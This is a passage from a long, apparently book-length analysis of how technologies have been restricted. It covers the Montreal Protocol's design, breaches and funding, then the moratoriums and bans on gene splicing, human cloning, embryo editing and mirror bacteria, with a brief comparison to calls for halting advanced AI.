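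In early 1988 DuPont was still unwilling to stop making CFCs. On 4 March its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic reductions. On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists convened by NASA, reported that ozone had also thinned over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere and that CFCs were mainly responsible for the Antarctic hole. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFC production.

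James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that DuPont changed sides largely for profit. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue, many companies could make them and margins were thin. Fewer competitors could make the new refrigerants, so DuPont could expect better returns from them. The profit motive probably explains why DuPont moved faster than its rivals once it decided to change. It explains the treaty itself less well, because DuPont had abandoned its research on substitutes years earlier and was still resisting a phase-out six months after the signing. The treaty largely created DuPont's commercial interest in substitutes. American refiners similarly defended the lead limits after paying for equipment to meet them.

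### How the treaty works

The Montreal Protocol limits production and consumption, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Fairly few factories made CFCs, so governments could check their output much more easily than leaks from hundreds of millions of refrigerators.

Each country measures its cuts from a baseline, which for CFCs in the richer countries is the amount they made and used in 1986. The treaty weights every chemical by its ozone depletion potential, the damage a tonne does to the ozone layer compared with a tonne of CFC-11. Suppose a country used 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and 500 tonnes of CFC-113, which has a weight of 0.8. Its baseline is 1,000 + 400 = 1,400 weighted tonnes, and a 50 per cent cut brings it to 700. It could get there by dropping CFC-113 and using 300 tonnes less CFC-11, or by keeping all its CFC-113 and using 700 tonnes less CFC-11. Like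 the trading of lead rights between refineries, this flexibility let countries start with the cheapest cuts.

Developing countries got ten more years for each step if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person. China and India still stayed out at first. They had done little to cause the problem and expected many more of their people to buy refrigerators. In 1990 the members agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay developing countries' extra costs of switching, such as replacing factory machinery. A committee with equal numbers from richer and developing countries decides how to spend the money. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

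The treaty also gave countries a strong reason to join by restricting trade with non-members. Members had to stop buying the controlled chemicals from non-members, and later stop selling to them. They also had to stop importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners, from those countries. A country that stayed out risked losing both suppliers and customers.

*Expanding the Watch* (Dulguerov, Kaveri and Moreno Valero, 2026) describes three panels of experts that advise the members. One assesses the science of the ozone layer, another the effects of its loss on health and the environment, and a third the available technology and its costs. Many of the technology panel's experts have worked in the industries that used CFCs, so they could tell diplomats which uses had a practical replacement.

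The panels also advise on exemptions. Under rules from 1992, a government can ask for an essential-use exemption for a use that is necessary for health or safety, or critical for society, and has no feasible alternative. Makers of asthma inhalers relied on these exemptions while they developed new propellants and tested them on patients, which took until the mid-2010s in some countries.

Adding a new chemical to the treaty requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. To tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers, members can adopt an "adjustment", which binds all of them six months after they receive formal notice, without ratification. Members try to agree on adjustments by consensus, but a two-thirds vote is enough if it includes majorities of both the richer and the developing countries.

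Adjustments turned the original 50 per cent cut into a phase-out within five years.

| Agreed at | CFC limit for richer countries | CFC limit for developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | half the 1986 level from 1998 | the same cuts, ten years later |
| London, 1990 | zero by 2000 | zero by 2010 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | zero by 1996 | zero by 2010 |

Governments moved towards stricter limits because of new evidence of ozone loss, and new substitutes made the limits cheaper to meet. The treaty had helped bring about those substitutes, since companies could expect the supply of CFCs to shrink. Under an amendment, members also began to phase out hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which companies had adopted as interim substitutes because they damage ozone much less than CFCs do. A 2007 adjustment brought the HCFC deadlines forward.

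Compliance was imperfect from the beginning. Russia missed the 1996 deadline and kept making CFCs until 2000, when foreign donors paid it to close its last plants. In the mid-1990s smugglers brought so much CFC into Miami that American officials ranked it second only to drugs among the port's illegal imports by value. When a country misses a target, the treaty's compliance committee usually agrees on a plan with it and offers help. Members can threaten to cut off the country's supplies or funding, but seldom need to.

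### Illegal CFC-11 from eastern China

A more serious breach became known in 2018. Countries had reported almost no CFC-11 production since the late 2000s, and the ban applied everywhere from 2010. Old insulating foam still leaked the gas, but those leaks should have been shrinking.

Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and colleagues tracked CFC-11 at remote stations around the world. In *Nature* in 2018 they reported that its concentration had been falling only half as fast since 2012 as in the previous decade. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter. Leaks from old foam or a change in the winds could not fully explain these changes. The difference in concentration between the hemispheres had also grown, which pointed to a new source in the north. Other gases in the same air suggested that it was in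 eastern Asia.

In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues narrowed down the source of the rise in CFC-11 emissions using measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Both stations are downwind of eastern China on some days and not on others. The researchers used weather models to work out where each air sample had been, and then which pattern of emissions best matched the peaks. They found that eastern mainland China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This explained at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. Nobody has located the rest with any confidence, partly because much of the world has no station close enough.

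The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile visited or telephoned Chinese foam makers, many of whom admitted to using CFC-11. It was cheaper than the legal alternatives and made good insulation. Some of those alternatives had become scarce because the treaty was phasing them out too.

The Chinese government at first doubted that its foam industry could account for such large emissions, but it inspected factories, closed illegal plants and increased its monitoring. In 2021 Montzka and colleagues reported that global emissions had dropped by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, returning to their 2008–2012 level. A companion study found that emissions from eastern China had also returned to about their earlier level. The episode probably delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly, because it ended soon after scientists exposed it.

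The CFC-11 case is mixed evidence on the three tests of a ban. A prohibited industry operated on a large scale for about six years, in a country that had reported full compliance and had received money from the Multilateral Fund to close its CFC plants. But CFCs mix through the whole atmosphere, so scientists could detect the violation without inspecting factories. In Sverdlovsk, by contrast, foreign scientists had to wait thirteen years for permission to visit. Scientists were also lucky in where the CFC-11 emissions came from. Dulguerov and colleagues report that the treaty's science panel later concluded that regional monitoring was not good enough to find the source of such emissions reliably.

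### Fumigant exemptions

Methyl bromide kills insects, weeds and fungi in soil before planting. Members added it to the treaty in 1992 and later agreed that richer countries would stop using it by 2005 and developing countries by 2015. They also allowed "critical-use" exemptions for growers who would suffer serious market disruption without it.

For 2005, the first year of the ban on methyl bromide, the United States obtained exemptions for more than a third of the amount it had used in 1991, largely for tomatoes and Californian strawberries. The treaty's members held a special meeting in 2004 because they could not agree on how much to allow. The total exempted then fell nearly every year as growers adopted other fumigants and new methods, and American farmers used their last exemption for strawberry fields in 2016. In the 2020s only a few countries have asked for exemptions, for small amounts.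 According to the Ozone Secretariat, the members decided in November 2026 that the committee on methyl bromide would normally need to report only every two years.

Critical-use exemptions delayed the ban on methyl bromide by about a decade but did not prevent it. For each exemption, governments had to submit a new application, with evidence, to experts and other governments that wanted the total exempted amount to shrink. European governments, by contrast, could issue emergency pesticide permits on their own authority.

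The treaty also exempts methyl bromide used to stop pests from crossing borders, with no end date and no limit on the amount. Ports still fumigate grain, timber and other cargo with about 10,000 tonnes of it a year.

### Leaks from permitted factories

The largest remaining gap in the treaty is feedstocks, the chemicals that factories use up in making something else. If a plant turns carbon tetrachloride, a strong ozone destroyer, into a refrigerant, very little of it should reach the air. Members therefore exempted feedstocks from the production limits, but they have to report them.

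This decision relied on an estimate from the 1990s that well-run plants leaked about 0.5 per cent of what they made, and on a forecast that feedstock use would decline. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) shows that both were wrong. Feedstock use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. Typical losses are about 3.6 per cent, with 2.5 points lost during production, 0.5 during transport and storage, and 0.6 when a factory converts the chemical into the final product. Losses of carbon tetrachloride are 4.3 per cent.

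The researchers then projected when chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere over the middle latitudes will return to their combined 1980 level. If leaks stay at the present rate, this will happen in about 2073. If factories cut their leaks to the 0.5 per cent that the treaty's drafters had assumed, it will happen in 2066. The delay could be from 6 to 11 years, mostly because nobody knows how fast the chemical industry will grow.

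Part of the growth comes from products that replace other restricted chemicals. Factories use carbon tetrachloride to make hydrofluoroolefins, newer refrigerants with very little effect on the climate. They also use HCFC-142b to make a plastic for electric car batteries. The feedstock exemption covered a use that seemed small and harmless, and it included no limit or review date in case the use grew. A group of governments discussed feedstocks at the treaty's 2025 meeting but could not agree, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), a reporting service on environmental talks.

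### When the substitutes need a phase-down

Many manufacturers replaced CFCs and HCFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). HFCs contain no chlorine and do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. A tonne of HFC-134a, the usual replacement in refrigerators and car air conditioning, warms the climate as much as about 1,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide over a century. CFCs are even worse for the climate, so the switch still reduced warming. But by 2016 HFC use was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

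That October, after seven years of talks, the members met in Kigali and agreed to bring HFCs under the treaty. This was the first time an ozone treaty had covered chemicals that do not deplete ozone. Governments chose the treaty because it already had a way to limit production, a fund, and a record of paying for new equipment. Countries that have ratified the Kigali Amendment follow three main schedules for cutting HFCs.

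| Countries | Limits begin | Final cut from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Richer countries | 2019 | 85 per cent by 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | 2024 | 80 per cent by 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states | 2028 | 85 per cent by 2047 |

The Kigali Amendment phases HFCs down rather than out because they remain hard to replace in a few products, such as some inhalers and aircraft fire extinguishers. By October 2026, 175 countries had ratified the amendment. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and almost all members had met their first targets. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites the 2022 scientific assessment's estimate that the amendment would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

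Atmospheric measurements of HFC-23 again disagree with what countries report. HFC-23 is an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22, and a tonne of it warms the climate about as much as 14,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Members are supposed to destroy as much of it as they can. Dulguerov and colleagues explain that emissions in 2023 should have been between 1,600 and 3,700 tonnes, based on reported production and destruction. Emissions estimated from atmospheric measurements were around 14,200 tonnes. The gap has lasted for years and, unlike the CFC-11 gap, has not closed since it was exposed. In November 2026 the members only encouraged countries to share their measurements voluntarily and asked the science panel for more analysis.

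### What one large ozone hole can show

The 2026 Antarctic ozone hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of records. It covered an average of 25 million square kilometres between 7 September and 13 October, according to NOAA (2026). At its greatest extent it was about 90 per cent as large as the record hole of September 2000. These figures alone do not show that the treaty has failed.

The 2025 hole shows why that would be a mistake. According to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO 2026), it was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, with a peak deficit of 36.7 million tonnes of ozone, against an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. CFCs last for decades, so the amount of chlorine over Antarctica barely changed between 2025 and 2026, but the weather did. In August and September 2026, the large atmospheric waves that normally disturb the polar vortex were unusually weak, so the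 vortex stayed wide and cold, and the clouds that release chlorine could form over a larger area.

Chlorine levels are better evidence of whether the treaty works. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that since about 2000, ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the hole appeared. NASA scientist Paul Newman, quoted by NOAA, estimated that the 2026 hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the chemicals were still at their 2000 peak. For the same reason, the small hole of 2025 did not prove that the treaty was succeeding either. If the treaty were failing, scientists would see chlorine level off or rise over several years, much as they saw CFC-11 decline too slowly after 2012.

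In 2009, Newman and colleagues modelled a world with no treaty, in which CFC production grew by 3 per cent a year. In their simulation, two thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. This is an extreme case, because it assumes that nobody would have acted even as the damage became obvious. Some countries would surely have restricted CFCs on their own. But the spray can bans of the 1970s had left world production about where it started, so scattered national rules would probably have achieved much less than the treaty.

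The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if countries kept to their existing policies. In the middle latitudes, ozone will return to its 1980 level before chlorine does, partly because carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere and slows the reactions that destroy ozone. Reimann and colleagues' dates for chlorine are therefore not directly comparable with these dates for ozone, but their finding suggests that full recovery could come later than the 2022 assessment projected.

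The next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), already has an executive summary, and the full report is due at the end of December. In November 2026, NOAA and NASA scientists still expected the ozone layer to recover later this century.

### Money and monitoring in 2026

The members returned to Kigali in November 2026 to decide how much to put into the Multilateral Fund for 2027–2029. Their technology panel had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The members agreed on $695 million, little more than half the lower figure. Only $360 million of that was new money, and the rest was left over from earlier years.

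The Ozone Secretariat calls this adequate. The campaign group EIA International reported that the US government argued in 2025 that the previous budget was too high, and the unspent $335 million gives that argument some support. But the fund now has to pay for two programmes at once, because developing countries are finishing the HCFC phase-out while they start to cut HFCs. If the money runs short, some of these countries may miss their targets, and the shortfall would be a reasonable excuse.

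Governments also failed to agree on new measures against illegal trade, or on how to run more monitoring stations in developing countries. One of the two kinds of monitoring involved measures the thickness of the ozone layer, which shows whether it is healing. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the network of ground stations taking these measurements is shrinking. Many of the instruments are old, and Japan has closed a centre that helped to calibrate those in Asia and the south-west Pacific. Satellites cover almost the whole planet, but scientists need accurate ground measurements to correct the satellite data.

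Other stations measure CFCs, HFCs and related gases, and these are the ones that can detect a violation. They are scarcest in the developing countries of the southern hemisphere and the tropics. If another company started making CFC-11 there, scientists would probably notice the extra gas in the global average after a few years, but they might not be able to tell which country it came from.

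## Gene splicing, human cloning and embryo editing, 1974 to 2026

Biologists have several times tried to restrict a technique before anyone sold it. CFCs, by contrast, had been on sale for more than forty years before anyone suspected that they destroyed ozone. An early restriction is easier to adopt because no company stands to lose sales. Its effect is harder to judge, because nobody knows how many people would otherwise have used the technique.

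### The pause on gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a piece of DNA out of one organism, join it to DNA from another and copy the result inside bacteria. They called the product recombinant DNA, and newspapers called the method gene splicing. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to take DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters and put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 another biologist asked him what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. Within two years Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a much simpler way to splice genes, so many laboratories would soon be able to try similar experiments.

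The National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to look into the risks, and he formed a committee. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists to put off two types of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. Time's *Doomsday* describes these as work with animal tumour viruses and work that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Cohen and Boyer were among the eleven who signed.

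Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody inspected laboratories, so this can only mean that no violation came to light. The claim is still plausible, because anyone who broke the moratorium would have had trouble publishing the result.

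The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists (Time counts 134) met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, along with lawyers and journalists. The scientists agreed to resume most of the work under containment. The riskier an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be, and for many experiments researchers would use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They still advised against a few experiments, such as copying genes from the most dangerous germs.

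These principles became the model for the guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, according to *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia entry. The first version, issued in June 1976, bound only researchers who took federal money, and some people thought it was too weak. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents studied them. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate gene splicing, but none became law.

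No accident happened, and tests showed that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the gut. NIH began to relax its guidelines at the end of 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. By then the technique had commercial value. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, which was racing others to isolate the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified, and later destroyed the copies it had made. American regulators approved insulin from gene-spliced bacteria in 1982.

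Several things made the pause of 1974 easy to keep. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and most of the American ones depended on one funder. The people who had invented the method asked for the pause themselves, and they asked for little. Most gene splicing could continue, and scientists knew that a conference would soon reconsider the rest. Those who feared that politicians would write stricter rules had another reason to comply. Nobody had a product to sell, either. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* acknowledged that the techniques had no practical application yet, but expressed confidence that they would have some.

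The organizers also left the most divisive subjects off the agenda, including germ weapons and genetically altering people. Soviet scientists attended while their government was setting up its secret weapons programme, which would use the same techniques.

The pause stopped the experiments. It probably prevented little harm, because they turned out to be much safer than people had feared, although nobody could have been sure of that in 1974.

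### Cloning after Dolly

In February 1997 Ian Wilmut, Keith Campbell and colleagues at the Roslin Institute in Scotland reported that they had cloned a sheep from a cell of an adult ewe's udder. They used nuclear transfer, in which a researcher removes the chromosomes from an egg, puts in the nucleus of a body cell (or fuses the whole cell with the egg), and uses an electric pulse or a chemical to make the egg start dividing. The embryo has almost exactly the same genes as the animal that supplied the body cell. The team reconstructed 277 eggs this way, of which 29 grew well enough to transfer into ewes, and one lamb, Dolly, was born.

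In *reproductive cloning*, a doctor would transfer the cloned embryo to a woman's womb so that she could have a baby. In *research cloning*, also called therapeutic cloning, scientists grow the embryo in a dish for five or six days and then take out its stem cells, which destroys it. The stem cells can develop into any tissue and would match the patient who supplied the nucleus. A government can ban reproductive cloning alone by forbidding the transfer to a womb, or ban both kinds by forbidding anyone to make a cloned embryo.

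Governments reacted within days of the announcement. In March 1997 President Bill Clinton barred federal money for cloning people and asked private researchers to hold off. In January 1998 the Council of Europe, a human rights organization that includes nearly every European country, opened for signature a protocol that forbids any attempt to create a person genetically identical to another, living or dead. It took effect in 2001 and binds about two dozen countries. Britain and Germany never joined the protocol's parent convention, which Britain considered too strict on embryo research and Germany too lax.

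National laws have mattered more. Germany's embryo law already covered cloning before Dolly. Britain hurried a ban through Parliament in 2001, after a court ruled that its existing law did not apply to cloned embryos. Japan's law of 2000, as translated on the government website Japanese Law Translation, forbids the transfer of cloned embryos to a womb in order to protect human dignity, safety and public order. China relied on health ministry rules until it changed its criminal code, which now covers the implantation of "genetically edited or cloned human embryos", according to BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome*.

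| Country | Reproductive cloning | Research cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | crime since 1991 | crime |
| Britain | crime since 2001 | lawful with a licence |
| Japan | crime since 2001 | lawful under strict rules |
| France | crime since 2004 | crime |
| China | crime since 2021 | lawful |
| India | forbidden by research guidelines, but no specific law | lawful with special approval |
| United States | no federal ban, though some states have one | lawful in most states, without federal money |

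The United States and India are thus the largest countries without a national law against cloning a baby. American regulators have said since 1998 that anyone who wanted to try would need their permission. The House of Representatives voted in 2001 and 2003 to ban both kinds of cloning, but the bills failed in the Senate, where many members wanted to protect research.

The same disagreement blocked a treaty. Almost every government supported a ban on reproductive cloning, and in 2001 France and Germany proposed that the United Nations draft one. But the United States, Costa Rica and others insisted that the ban also cover research cloning. Countries that allowed such research refused, and in November 2003 a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the discussion.

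Governments eventually gave up on a treaty, and on 8 March 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions (United Nations, 2005). It calls on countries to prohibit all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life, a phrase that each side could read as it liked. Britain voted against the declaration because it did not explicitly allow research cloning, and said that it would not affect British laboratories, according to a report at the time by the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity. Opponents had already argued after the committee vote that such a divided result carried little political weight (*Times Higher Education's UN resolution against human cloning lacks political weight, say opponents (2005)*). A treaty against reproductive cloning alone, which nearly everyone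 wanted, would probably have passed if some governments had not insisted on a total ban.

### Is cloning a person still out of reach?

For years the technical obstacles to human cloning looked almost as strong as the legal ones. The South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk announced in 2004 that he had obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo, but investigators found that he had faked his results. Primate eggs proved harder to work with than those of sheep or cattle.

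In 2013, Shoukhrat Mitalipov and colleagues in Oregon finally obtained stem cells from human embryos cloned from the cells of a foetus and a baby. Two other groups did the same with cells from adults the next year. The cloned embryos reached roughly the stage at which fertility clinics transfer ordinary embryos to the womb. Nobody is known to have shown whether a cloned human embryo could develop much further.

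In January 2018 scientists in Shanghai reported the first monkeys cloned by nuclear transfer from body cells. They had transferred 79 embryos made from foetal cells into 21 surrogate mothers, and two healthy monkeys were born. They also transferred 181 embryos made from adult cells into 42 surrogates, and two monkeys were born but soon died. In 2024 another Chinese team reported a cloned rhesus monkey that had lived for more than two years. The team had transferred 11 embryos, after giving each the placenta-forming tissue of a normal embryo.

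Cloning a person therefore no longer looks impossible, though it would still be reckless. If the results were similar to those in monkeys, a doctor would need many women willing to supply eggs or carry pregnancies, most of the pregnancies would fail, and some babies might die soon after birth.

### What the cloning ban proves

Campaigners for a halt to advanced AI often cite human cloning as proof that the world can refuse a technology. In their favor, nobody has shown that a cloned person exists, almost thirty years after the birth of Dolly the sheep. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious sect that believes aliens created humanity, claimed in December 2002 that a cloned baby had been born, but never let anyone test her. Meanwhile, animal cloning became an ordinary business where people wanted it and the law allowed it. An American company will clone a dog for about $50,000, and polo players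 ride cloned horses.

It is unclear how much of that to credit to the bans. Barnett and colleagues, whose case for technological inevitability came up earlier, think human cloning was easy to give up because its payoff is slow. A clone of a brilliant scientist or soldier would take about twenty years to grow up, in different surroundings, and might want to do something else, so no army would gain much from cloning. Infertile couples can usually use in vitro fertilization (IVF) or donated eggs and sperm, so few need cloning to have a child.

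Comparing countries gives this argument some support. The United States has thousands of fertility doctors and no federal ban on human cloning, yet no cloned baby is known to have been born there either, so a criminal statute is evidently unnecessary. But the United States is a poor example of a country without restrictions, because American doctors still faced regulators who claimed authority over cloning, laws in some states, and the risk of losing their licences.

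Research cloning is lawful in many countries, but it faded anyway because a substitute ended most of the demand, as happened with DDT on cotton. In 2006 and 2007 the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka and others showed how to turn ordinary adult cells into cells much like those from an embryo, without using eggs. Wilmut himself announced that he would stop trying to clone human embryos and use the new method instead.

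Some people also said they would defy the bans. Panayiotis Zavos, a fertility specialist who worked in the United States, said that he had transferred cloned embryos to several women abroad and that none had given birth. Nobody confirmed this. If his claim is true, the law and his colleagues' disapproval did not keep him from trying, and he did not succeed because cloning so often fails.

Still, these explanations are hard to separate. Demand is weak partly because most people find the idea repellent. Gallup has asked Americans about human cloning since 2001, and more than 80 per cent have usually called it morally wrong. The failure rate may be high partly because the bans keep anyone from practising. A few determined clinics in a rich country with permissive laws might have lowered it over thirty years, as IVF clinics lowered theirs. So moral revulsion and law probably helped keep a small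 demand from growing into a trade. The case shows that a restriction can last for decades when few people want what it forbids. It is weak evidence about technologies that many people badly want, and embryo editing provides the closest evidence on those.

### He Jiankui's edited babies

Gene editing changes DNA at a chosen place, and after 2012 a tool called CRISPR made it much cheaper and easier. Editing the cells of a sick adult affects only that patient. But a change made to an early embryo can reach nearly every cell of the person it becomes, including eggs or sperm, and so pass to later generations. In October 2015 a UNESCO committee said that doctors should alter the genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and "without enacting modifications for descendants" (UN News, 2015).

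On 26 November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, confirmed that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells, for couples in which the man had the virus. The edits had little medical purpose, since clinics could already wash sperm to keep the father's HIV from reaching the child. They also did not reproduce the natural mutation known to protect people from the virus. A third edited child was born later.

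China's rules at the time forbade using edited embryos to start a pregnancy but set no specific penalty. He Jiankui's university dismissed him. In December 2019 a court found that he and two colleagues had forged ethics papers and practised medicine illegally. It sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. His colleagues received shorter sentences. A later change to the criminal code set penalties for using either edited or cloned embryos in this way.

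The case exposed a weakness in relying on professional disapproval. Several American scientists had known of He's plans or of the pregnancy. Some advised him against going ahead, but none told the public. The world found out when a journalist noticed his entry in a Chinese register of clinical trials. Unlike illegal CFC production, embryo editing releases nothing detectable from another country.

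Somebody also broke the rule quickly. Scientists first reported editing human embryos in April 2015, and the twins were born about three and a half years later. Cloning and embryo editing had faced much the same revulsion and legal barriers, but editing fits into ordinary IVF, takes far fewer eggs than cloning, and appeals to parents who fear passing on a disease. One ambitious man's actions are weak evidence for a general conclusion, but the contrast with cloning suggests that ease and demand matter at least as much as disapproval.

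### Moratoriums and start-ups

In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called for a global moratorium on starting pregnancies with edited embryos. One of them was Paul Berg, whose letter on gene splicing had appeared 45 years earlier. They suggested a fixed period of perhaps five years in which no country would allow such pregnancies. After that, each country could decide for itself, provided it gave notice, consulted others and had broad agreement at home. Governments did not adopt the plan. In May 2025 three organizations that represent gene therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium.

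Some governments have replaced guidelines with laws. Japan's guidelines carried no penalties, and a government panel agreed in December 2025 that the country needed them, according to JST (2025), a government science agency. On 17 July 2026 parliament made it a crime to transfer an edited embryo to the womb of a woman or an animal, punishable by up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million yen, or both. Basic research stays lawful, but scientists must submit their plans to the government and wait 60 days before they begin (*Jiji Press' Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"*). Japan's controls on cloning also apply at the transfer to the womb.

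The American restriction is more fragile because Congress has to renew it every year. Since late 2015, a provision in the annual spending laws has stopped the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering trials that would use edited embryos to start a pregnancy. Nobody can lawfully run such a trial without the FDA's permission, so the provision works as a ban. In 2019 a House subcommittee briefly dropped it.

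By 2025 at least three American start-ups hoped to edit embryos, although none had much staff or equipment. Manhattan Genomics says it wants to end genetic disease, and has recruited an IVF doctor and two specialists in primate reproduction as contributors, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*. Bootstrap Bio is interested in raising intelligence. Preventive, a San Francisco company, has raised about $30 million from investors including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, according to Particle.news' *Altman and Armstrong Back Embryo-Editing Startup Preventive*.

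Preventive could try to avoid the American rule by working abroad. Katherine Long, a reporter who investigated the company, told the radio station KQED that it was looking at other jurisdictions, possibly the United Arab Emirates, where she said embryo editing is legal. Particle.news' *Altman, Mulherin and Armstrong Back $30 Million Embryo-Editing Startup Preventive* mentions reports that the company had found an interested couple, but Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, denies working with any couple or preparing to implant an embryo. He says the company is doing laboratory research that it will publish.

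Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease have an alternative to embryo editing, because a clinic can test their IVF embryos and transfer one without the mutation. Demand for editing would be much larger if it could reliably give children traits that their parents' own embryos lack. Nobody can do that now, since traits such as intelligence depend on thousands of genes with tiny effects, so the bans on embryo editing have not yet been tested against that larger demand.

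### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in *Science* against mirror bacteria, which do not exist but might eventually be built in a laboratory. Many of the molecules in living things come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses almost entirely left-handed amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms, and it could not arise through evolution.

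The WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains why this could be catastrophic. Immune systems and the natural predators of bacteria recognize germs partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to stop mirror bacteria. They could infect people, animals and plants and spread through the environment, and most antibiotics would not work on them. The WHO sees few benefits in creating mirror life. Individual mirror molecules could make longer-lasting drugs, but chemists can produce the molecules without a living organism.

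The signatories wrote that nobody should create mirror organisms "unless compelling evidence emerges" that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. This moratorium has a condition for ending it, but its supporters, unlike the gene splicers of 1974, do not expect to resume the work. Some gave up their own projects. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been trying to build a mirror cell and stopped after learning of the risks, according to The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn*.

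Some scientists consider the danger exaggerated. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus (*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*) that some mirror molecules have provoked strong immune responses in animals and that several common antibiotics should still work. He expects drug-resistant natural germs to be a greater threat. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reports his complaint that the warning said too little about how the immune system might respond. Researchers can study much of this with harmless mirror molecules, and some funders now pay for that work. But a mirror organism would be safe only if Perrin were right about people, crops and wild species alike, and even then the benefit of building it would be small.

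Restrictions on mirror organisms have come quickly, given how remote a prospect they are. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy said they would not fund attempts to make them, according to ECOticias, an environmental news site. The American government went further on 20 July 2026 with its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which bars federal money for research that makes germs more dangerous. Under a footnote, this includes creating mirror organisms. An institution that breaks the policy can lose federal life science funding for up to five years.

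This is a partial ban that works through federal funding, like the NIH guidelines of 1976. Private laboratories without federal funds are only "strongly encouraged" to follow the policy, and according to its text, stopping all such research would take further legislation. The policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). The experts quoted there fear that limits on carefully regulated research will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks, an objection that has some force for natural germs but very little for mirror germs.

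No treaty deals specifically with mirror life. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids making a mirror germ as a weapon, but it allows peaceful research. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes an international code of conduct and voluntary pledges by scientists and funders, which could lead to laws. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) urge the United States to renounce mirror life even if it suspects others of pursuing it, and to work with China from the start. Nixon renounced germ weapons on similar terms in 1969, and the Soviet Union later violated the convention. Kalra and colleagues would reply that a mirror germ endangers whoever makes it, so matching a rival's programme would only add to the danger.

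A rule on mirror life would also have to be followed far more strictly than the rules on embryos were. He Jiankui's violation affected three children, and governments could tighten the law afterwards. Kalra and colleagues warn that even the first successful mirror organism might be impossible to contain. Sebastian Oehm, one of the scientists calling for caution, therefore wants the limit set well short of a living cell. Others object that some of the intermediate steps would make useful research tools, and biologists have not agreed on which steps to give up.

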